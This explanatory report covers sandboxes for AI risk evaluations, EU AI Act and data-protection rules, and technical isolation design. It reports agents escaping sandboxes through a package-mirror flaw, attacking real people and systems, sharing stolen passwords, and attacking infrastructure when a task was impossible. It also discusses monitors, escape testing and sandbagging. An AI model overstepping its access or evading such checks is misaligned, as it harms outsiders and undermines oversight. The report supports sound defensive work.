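# Isolated test environments for evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI models with protected data

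## What is an isolated test, and what data is protected?

An isolated test environment, or sandbox, is a set of computers and simulated services in which an AI model can act without reaching live systems or the public internet. AI companies and government institutes use sandboxes to find out what harm a model could do before large numbers of people can use it. During a test, the model might attack a mock server or write a fraudulent email that nobody receives.

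The most informative tests often need realistic material, such as patient records, office mailboxes, newspaper articles or chapters of novels. Much of this material is personal data or under copyright, and European law restricts its use even on an isolated computer. The subject therefore involves both engineers and lawyers, who use some of the same words, such as "sandbox", to mean different things.

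### Models, providers and evaluations

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and serve as a component in many products. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which produces text and computer code in reply to written instructions. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the term similarly but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model being tested a month before its release may therefore fall outside the legal definition, but the term includes it here. In the Act, an AI system is the working product around a model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant.

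The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers, but a public institute that tests their models is not. This report uses "evaluators" for both the institute's staff and the provider's own testers.

A risk evaluation is a structured test of what harm a model can do, or tends to do. The two can differ, since a model may be able to write a convincing scam letter but refuse nearly every time someone asks for one. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers meet their duties under the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the evaluation methods it names. These include sets of questions, standard benchmarks, practical tasks, simulations and adversarial testing, in which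 testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Evaluators who want to know whether a model could help somebody handle a dangerous virus might write two hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods. A program sends the model each question, compares the reply with an answer key and calculates the percentage correct. The model only reads and returns text in a simple test like this, so isolating the test mostly means keeping the questions and replies on machines that the evaluators control.

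A cyber exercise needs much more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that imitate real ones. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test from July 2026, describes how evaluators usually set a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave the model to work on it alone over many steps. A model set up this way is an agent, meaning it can take actions, such as running commands, to pursue a task. It might scan the network, find a machine with a weak password, log in and copy a file, which would be a break-in if done on a real network without permission.

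Evaluators often test a model with fewer safeguards than the released version has. These safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and monitoring of use. AISI had the developers' cyber filters switched off for its July exercise, because a filter that stops an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. Isolation is especially important in capability tests partly because the tested model may be more dangerous than the version the public will get.

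### Sealed tests, limited access and live trials

Tests differ in how much of the outside world the model can reach. In a sealed test it can reach none of it, and any server, website or colleague it meets is simulated. A cyber range without an internet link is a sealed test, and so is the virus questionnaire if it runs on the evaluators' own machines.

In a test with limited outside access, the evaluators allow certain outside connections and block the rest. For example, an agent that writes software may need to download a code library, so the evaluators allow connections only to one software repository. An egress control is a technical limit on which outside addresses an environment can reach.

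How much access a sandbox allows can matter more than whether there is a sandbox at all. In the July exercise, AISI ran its agents on virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which separated them from the institute's other systems. But it deliberately gave them open internet access so that they could fetch tools, and in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI correctly said that no agent had escaped its sandbox, since the internet access was part of the set-up. "Sandboxed" is therefore a poor description of a test unless the reader also knows what the agents were isolated from.

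A live trial tests an AI system with real users. For example, a bank might let a few hundred customers try a new assistant for a month, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may act on it. The AI Act's term is "testing in real-world conditions", which covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The Act defines participants as "subjects" and also defines their informed consent.

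Whether a test is a live trial also matters legally. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act (text available from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

### The regulatory sandbox

An AI regulatory sandbox is a legal programme in which a public authority supervises the development of an AI system for a limited time. It is not a technical environment, but people often confuse the two because both are called sandboxes. According to FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, the idea came from financial regulation in the mid-2010s, where companies tried out new products under a regulator's guidance, sometimes with exemptions from particular rules.

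A regulatory sandbox under the EU AI Act starts with a sandbox plan, in which the company and the authority agree on the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. Under the Act's *Chapter VI*, the authority then offers guidance and supervision, helps to identify risks, and at the end writes an exit report that the company may use as evidence that it complies with the Act. Participation is voluntary, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, and a 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to set one up at EU level for certain AI systems.

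A regulatory sandbox does not require a sealed computer, and may even include testing in real-world conditions. A provider can also build a sealed cyber range and run it for years without any authority taking part. The European Digital Innovation Hubs, an EU-supported network that advises companies, similarly distinguish regulatory sandboxes from the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities. The facilities supply technical support and a physical place to test, while in a regulatory sandbox an authority helps a company navigate the law. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the technical environment.

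### Personal data and copyrighted works

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* lists a name, a home address, an internet address and a cookie identifier as examples. Details that look harmless separately, such as a job title, a village and a year of birth, can also be personal data if together they point to one person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data.

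Data can still fall under the GDPR after names are removed. If a hospital replaces each patient's name with a number and keeps the list linking the two in a separate place, the records are pseudonymised. The European Commission still counts them as personal data because someone can restore the link. They stop being personal data only if they are anonymised in a way that nobody can reverse. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the definition so that data might not count as personal even though it could be used to identify someone. As of October 2026, the member states' governments wanted to keep the present wording and had yet to begin talks with the European Parliament, according to White's report *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

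The GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of personal data except in limited circumstances. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists these categories: data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person. The prohibition covers tests on medical records because they contain health data.

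A copyrighted work is a piece of creative expression in which somebody holds rights, such as a novel, news article, photograph, song or film. Copyright also covers computer programs and databases, which matters when evaluators fill a simulated company with software. It protects expression but not ideas, methods or mathematical concepts. An evaluator may therefore write a new question about a fact from a textbook, but copying the textbook's own exercises may infringe copyright.

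According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, copyright arises automatically in most countries, without registration, and also covers material published on the internet, which people often wrongly assume is free to use. An article on an open website stays protected until the copyright term ends, which under the main international treaty, the Berne Convention, is at least 50 years after the author's death. Until then, a user generally needs the owner's permission, a licence or a legal exception. Performers, record producers and broadcasters hold similar rights, known as related rights.

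"Protected data" here means personal data and works under copyright or related rights. EU law also uses the phrase more broadly. The Data Governance Act deals with the re-use of data that public bodies hold and cannot simply publish. Its Article 3, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 9)*, has four grounds of protection: personal data, other people's intellectual property, commercial confidentiality and statistical confidentiality. Commercial confidentiality would cover the prices a supplier quoted to a ministry, and statistical confidentiality would cover a firm's individual answers to a national survey. An evaluator may well have to keep such figures confidential, but they are protected data in the narrower sense only if they also concern an identifiable person or form part of a protected work.

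### Where protected data enters a test

Protected data most obviously enters a test through the questions. To check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, evaluators might build questions from real patients' case notes, which contain health data. To check whether it has memorised a novel, they might give it the opening lines of a chapter and ask it to continue, so the question itself contains part of a protected work.

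The simulated environment can also contain protected data. A cyber range that imitates a company needs mailboxes, a staff directory and shared folders, and an agent may behave differently if these look fake. Copying real ones is a quick way to make them realistic. But even if the evaluators set a harmless task ("find the file with the payroll password"), the agent may read the correspondence of several hundred real employees to complete it.

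Protected data in a model's outputs is harder to plan for, because it can appear even when the evaluators put none into the test. Models can reproduce passages and facts from their training data. An agent that has to invent a customer list might include a real person's name and telephone number, and a model asked for a poem in a certain style might reproduce a published one. Under a measure in the Code of Practice, providers limit the likelihood that their released models produce outputs that infringe copyright.

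The last category is stored transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning, actions and outputs that evaluators keep to study a run afterwards. A transcript contains a copy of any protected data that came up during the run, and it is usually kept after the test ends. It may also contain information that nobody expected. During AISI's July exercise, one agent researched the volunteers who maintain a public software project and tried to contact real people. AISI then reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. That agent's transcripts almost certainly include details about people who had no connection with the test, and AISI needed them to establish what had happened to those people.

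### What isolation settles

Isolation controls where data and actions can go. The law also governs a separate matter, whether anyone may copy and use the data in the first place.

Under data protection law, "processing" covers almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it, whatever the technology or place of storage. An evaluator who loads patient records onto a server with no network connection has begun to process them, even if no model ever reads them. A sealed environment helps a good deal with one of the GDPR's seven principles for such processing, integrity and confidentiality, but much less with the others. The evaluator still needs a lawful ground for using the records, has to respect the purpose for which the hospital collected them, and should take no more of them than the test requires.

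Copyright similarly covers copies on a sealed server, because the owner's rights include control over reproduction. Such a copy may harm the owner less because nobody outside the laboratory will read it, but the evaluator still needs permission or an applicable exception, such as the EU's exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of digital text and data).

The AI Act leaves both bodies of law in place. The provision that exempts pre-release testing from the Act also requires such testing to follow other applicable Union law, so the exemption does not let a provider use whatever data it likes.

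Some tests, conversely, use no protected data but are not isolated. Evaluators can fill a cyber range with invented employees and software they wrote themselves, which avoids legal difficulty over the contents, and then connect it to the open internet. The people on the other end of the connection then have no protection from the agent.

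## Which rules require providers to test their models?

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A provider can cite this duty when it wants to use patient records or published novels in a test. However, the duty covers only a small number of models and does not specify where to run the tests or what data to use.

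### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduces Article 51, which puts a model in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

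Capabilities take time to measure, so the Act also has a criterion based on computing power. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A provider can usually work out this figure in advance. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. A model can therefore fall into the category before anybody has tested it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider hasn't reported.

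The duty to evaluate models in Article 55 does not apply to providers of less capable general-purpose models. Under Article 53, these providers must document how they tested a model and what they found, though some open-source providers are exempt.

### What Article 55 requires

Providers of AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

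Article 55 sets no deadline for the evaluation. *Recital 114* is more specific, although the Act's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation and create no duties of their own. It calls for the necessary evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. It also calls for risk assessment to continue throughout the model's life.

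This seems to clash with Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release from the Act. The most likely reading is that the Act does not regulate how a provider tests a model before release, but that a provider breaches Article 55 from the day it releases a model without an adequate evaluation.

Article 55 does not specify what data providers must use in an evaluation. A provider could comply using invented patient records and newly written stories if the resulting tests were good enough. The GDPR determines whether the duty to test can serve as a legal basis for using personal data.

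### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that follow neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard, once one exists, must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, whose final text is in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models.

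Signatories of the Code run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release. The full assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Its evaluations must follow Appendix 3, which requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

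Internal validity means the result is accurate for the setting in which the evaluators measured it. In a cyber exercise, evaluators might repeat the runs under different conditions, keep the solutions out of the model's training data and read the transcripts closely. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is harder if a test uses hospital records that the evaluators cannot share. The Code's suggestions include releasing adequate amounts of the evaluation data securely to the AI Office.

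The Code also requires evaluators to find out what a model can really do, which it calls elicitation. Evaluators must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. They must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and give it tools like those it will have in products. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. The safeguards must also be tested separately against attacks. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

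The provider then writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include the evaluation results, an explanation of how the evaluators ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release.

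These requirements matter for protected data because a random sample from a test on real mailboxes may contain private correspondence. Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Code recognises that other EU law continues to apply, but a provider would do better to deal with names before it builds the test than when the report is due.

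### Does the Code require isolation?

Because testers may need unusually deep access to a model, Appendix 3 requires providers to consider the risks to the model's security and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". It does not require a sealed environment. The quoted wording is mainly about protecting the model from theft or leaks, and much less about protecting outsiders from the model.

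Appendix 4 of the Code, on security, covers sandboxes as a defence against insider threats, which can include an AI model itself. The European Commission's text lists "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation" as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies its own parameters outside its developer's control. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may use a different method if it achieves the same objective. It may also phase in protections as a model becomes more capable, and the security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

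The Code therefore makes sandboxing the default against one danger and lets the provider decide how to design the sandbox. It does not require providers to run tests without internet access. AISI's virtual machines had open internet access in July and would arguably still fit the listed example.

This still would not allow a provider to test carelessly. Signatories may proceed with developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, including the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office could argue that testing a strong hacking agent on an open connection fails that standard. But this argument would depend on the facts of the case, whereas compliance with a rule requiring a sealed network would be much easier to check.

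### Sealed tests and live trials

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers AI models as well as systems, but it excludes real-world testing. The Act's definitions complicate this division between sealed and live tests for general-purpose models.

The definition of real-world testing covers only an AI *system* tested for its *intended purpose*, and a model alone is not a system. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, an AI agent typically is a system, so an agent in a cyber exercise probably is too. But breaking into networks is unlikely to be its intended purpose. On a literal reading, then, a capability test with an open internet connection is not "testing in real-world conditions", even if the agent attacks a real company. A court might read the phrase more broadly. If it did not, the exemption would cover the test, and only other laws, such as those on hacking,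 data protection and liability, would protect the company.

Article 60 sets conditions for live trials of certain high-risk AI systems outside a regulatory sandbox. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model and wants to try it on real applicants must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get approval, which it can generally assume after 30 days without an answer. Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions, and the trial may last up to six months, with one possible extension of another six. These conditions do not apply to the model provider's own evaluation of the underlying model, unless the provider is also running a trial of a high-risk system.

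The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only testing done before a model is released. It is less clear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses internally and never releases. Andrš (2026) discusses such models in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, written after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

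The legal text gives some support to both sides. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a purely internal model does not obviously meet that definition. However, the Act also covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system is treated as having placed the model on the market. The recital excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal agent that helps to build the company's next product may well not qualify for that exclusion.

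### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission, through its AI Office, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, obtain access to it, and order corrective measures, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit is small for this work, with 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

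The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new that the Commission has publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

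The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, left Articles 2(8), 51 and 55 unchanged. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, but gave providers of general-purpose models no extra time to comply with Article 55. It also extended Article 60, on real-world testing, to AI in more regulated products and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow trials for another group of products, including vehicles.

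One amendment, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), directly affects the data that providers can use in tests. It extends an existing permission to use special categories of personal data so that it covers providers of AI models generally. They may use such data only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, and when other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. A provider could rely on this permission to check whether a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, but not to test whether the model can help to make a weapon.

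### Can a failed test be a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The failure of a test environment counts only if it leads to one of these harms. A leak of patient records from a test could qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

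The Code sets deadlines for a first report. They run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
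| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code that definition prevails if the two conflict. A provider whose agent broke into a company but did little damage could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The stronger reading is that a signatory should still report a serious breach, because the Code mentions cyberattacks explicitly and sets a deadline for reporting them.

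If an agent escapes its environment and someone stops it before it does harm, the event is probably a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, but the provider may still have to reassess its safety framework or update the Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of it later.

If a model is unreleased, the provider can argue that Article 2(8) exempts the whole test from the Act, including the duty to report. This argument is harder for signatories of the Code to make because they commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release.

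高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. If he was right, the reporting system did not give the authorities early warning of the kind of event it should cover. However, the AI Office may have received a confidential report that he did not know about.

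### California and the United Kingdom

California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. The law sets no evaluation standard comparable to Article 55. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A break-in that exposed only data would probably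 fall outside the definition. The UK has relied on cooperation instead of a general legal duty to test. AISI evaluates models by agreement, so its access depends largely on developers' willingness to provide it.

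## How is an isolated test environment built and run?

In most agent tests, the model runs outside the sandbox, on its provider's servers or the evaluators' own. The sandbox contains the computer that the model operates. A program called the harness turns the model's written commands into actions on that computer and sends back the results as text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) uses "testing harness" more broadly, for all the controls, monitoring and workflows around a test, but the narrower meaning is more useful here.

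Many of the details below come from Inspect, AISI's testing software, which has been open source since 2024.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose evaluators want to test whether an agent can find the payroll password of an invented company with a mail server, a file server and twelve employees. The harness creates fresh machines for this run and copies in the files the task needs. It then sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a text editor.

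The model replies with a proposed action, perhaps a command that lists the shared folders. The reply is only text, so no command has run yet. The harness checks that the model may use that tool and passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it under an account with few privileges. The harness records the output and adds it to the conversation, and the model proposes its next step. A long run can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

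Most controls act after the agent proposes an action and before it is carried out. The harness can log a command, refuse it, or hold it while a monitor checks it, so the harness should run somewhere the agent cannot reach. AISI's documentation says that work such as running shell commands very often needs a dedicated, isolated environment. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on for renting sandboxes from cloud companies, keeps the Inspect program on the evaluator's own machine and runs each attempt at a task in a separate sandbox.

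Inspect also has a "local" sandbox setting, which runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* warns users to choose it only if the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. A configuration file that mentions a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that the agent is isolated.

The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or computing power. *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends enforcing time limits from outside the sandbox, because code inside it can ignore an internal timer or start further processes. A scoring program then compares the submitted password with the right one. In other tests it has to inspect the machine, for example to check whether the agent repaired a faulty program, so scoring has to finish before the machine is deleted.

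Finally, the harness deletes the machines, their temporary storage and any credentials it issued for the run, so the next run starts without leftover data. If a crash leaves machines behind, evaluators can remove one environment or all of them with a command described in AISI's *inspect sandbox*. The evaluators keep the score, the settings and the transcript.

### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected networks

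A container runs programs as though they had a computer to themselves, but it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network connections. Containers prevent ordinary accidents well, such as an agent deleting the evaluators' files, but they are weaker against a skilled attacker because a flaw in the shared kernel or an overly permissive setting can expose the host.

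A virtual machine has its own kernel, and separate software, the hypervisor, keeps it apart from the host. An agent that took over the entire virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor. However, every virtual machine has to start a full operating system from a large disk image. As a compromise, a product called gVisor gives a container a substitute kernel, so that untrusted code does not deal with the host's kernel directly. According to the documentation of Ray, software for running programs across many computers, a gVisor sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds and uses very little additional memory.

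A physically disconnected, or air-gapped, network has no cable or radio link to anything outside. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that experts recommend such networks after the incidents of 2026. However, an agent cannot work without access to its model. A provider can install a copy of the model on the disconnected network. An outside institute usually reaches the model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It would lose that access if it disconnected. Full disconnection therefore suits providers' own tests, tests at a provider's premises, and models that anyone can download.

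| | Strength | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Weakest, because containers share the host's kernel | Low; starts quickly, and many fit on one server | Good for a single Linux machine, poor for an office network with Windows computers |
| Virtual machine | Stronger, because an escape also has to defeat the hypervisor | Higher; each needs its own operating system, memory and disk image | High; can imitate most company computers and networks |
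| Physically disconnected network | Strongest against reaching the internet, but does not separate the machines within it | Highest; needs its own hardware, a local copy of the model, and staff to carry updates in and results out | As good as the machines on it, but every website and outside service has to be a copy or a simulation |

The choice of environment depends on what the agent can do in the test. AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, released in August 2025, offers ordinary containers, a system for running many containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Under an accompanying protocol, evaluators consider three kinds of isolation separately: which tools the model has, how well the host is protected, and which outside systems the model can reach. A multiple-choice test on laboratory methods gives the model no tools, so the other two hardly matter. A test of whether a model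 can write working software needs a well-protected host but often no network access. A cyber exercise needs strict isolation of all three kinds.

Evaluators can also put one layer inside another. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI tested how well agents break out of containers. It placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escaped would only reach a second barrier. A second barrier helps most when it does not share a weakness with the first. Two containers on the same host, for example, both depend on that host's kernel.

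### The network and its substitutes

The safest egress control blocks every outside address except those on a short list. It should run outside the machines the agent uses, since an agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall on its own machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a stricter default for cyber tests, allowing no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's API.

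Many tasks need something that looks like the internet, so evaluators build substitutes. Inspect can create several machines for one task, including a web server for an invented company's site and a mail server. The mail server can accept every message the agent sends and deliver it only to simulated inboxes. Invented companies should have web addresses that cannot belong to anyone, such as those ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve for testing. This easy precaution matters because a fictional target in one of Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website.

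Software packages are harder to replace. An agent that writes code may need any of thousands of code libraries, which programmers normally download from public registries. OpenAI's technical report describes the usual solution, an internal server called a mirror that supplies the packages so that the sandbox never contacts the public registry. In some of OpenAI's tests, the agent could also view web pages through a central cache that restricted what it could fetch.

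A mirror is safer than an open connection, but it is still a program that the agent can send requests to. If the mirror is connected to the internet, a flaw in it can give the agent internet access too, which is how OpenAI's agents got out in July. The company had already blocked the vulnerable paths it knew of and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make, but agents then found a different flaw. Evaluators can avoid the problem by filling the mirror before the test and then disconnecting it from the internet. The agent then couldn't install a package that nobody thought to include, but this is an acceptable limitation in most tests of dangerous abilities.

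Agents also need credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The invented company's credentials should be fake and work only on the simulated machines. Real ones, such as a key to the package mirror, should expire quickly and be easy to revoke, as the Australian guidance recommends. Anthropic requires partners to keep the API key outside the environment. A relay can add the key to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so an agent will not find the key even if it searches every file on its machine.

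Evaluators often run the same test hundreds of times at once, and these runs should not be able to affect one another. Runs on separate machines can still do so if all the machines can write to the same server. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for the package mirror, and they used it to leave one another messages, files and stolen passwords. The company has since removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Sharing can also distort the results, because if agents can read one another's solutions, a hundred successes may include only one that was found independently.

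### Monitoring and automatic shutdown

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, so a person or an automated system has to monitor the run. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, which can reveal what an agent did but comes too late to stop it.

In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, for its internal cyber tests. It looks for agents that probe aggressively for a way out or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first matters because an agent can issue its next command within seconds, much faster than an employee can read an alert.

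Anthropic's partners must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor may be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be given the scope of the exercise so that it can distinguish an attack on the mock mail server, which is the purpose of the test, from an attack on a real one.

Some of these three kinds of evidence are more reliable than others. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A record of network connections does not depend on what the model writes about itself, so a simple rule that ends the run after any connection to an unlisted address is a useful backup, though it would miss misconduct inside the sandbox.

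A test environment can also fail because of a human decision. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued for another week, until the mirror broke down under the load. Evaluators should decide beforehand which events end a test, and name a person who can end it without asking permission. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. Programs that the agent started may keep running after the model stops, so a shutdown should also cut the network connection and revoke the credentials.

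When shutdown is automatic, a false alarm ends a legitimate run. If evaluators count that run as a failure, the model will look less capable than it is. They should record stopped runs separately and repeat those that the monitor ended by mistake.

### The changes of August to October 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident and committed to three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists these as tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how the institute designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It calls these changes a first phase. The tighter internet controls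 may make some tests less realistic, since a real attacker can fetch tools from the internet.

The design of a test can make an agent more likely to leave the test's boundaries. Anthropic now requires partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. In a mild example at OpenAI in May, a training task was unintentionally impossible because the agent needed documents on Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. After a long search for alternatives, it attacked the package mirror.

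Anthropic also now requires prompts to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to express limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt said there was no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. The models largely treated the real computers they found as part of the simulation. An instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong, but it does not replace a firewall, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

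Before a series of runs, partners should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff supervise this test closely, and it runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic argues for this much preparation because a flaw that an agent would rarely find can still turn up in a test that runs thousands of times.

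These conditions apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally. If a partner's test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner assess whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This goes well beyond the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic introduced the rules for partners because the incidents it disclosed in July took place in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with that company, whose environment had internet access that neither side knew about. Anthropic says that precautions on both sides, such as carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live, could have prevented the incidents or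 made them less likely.

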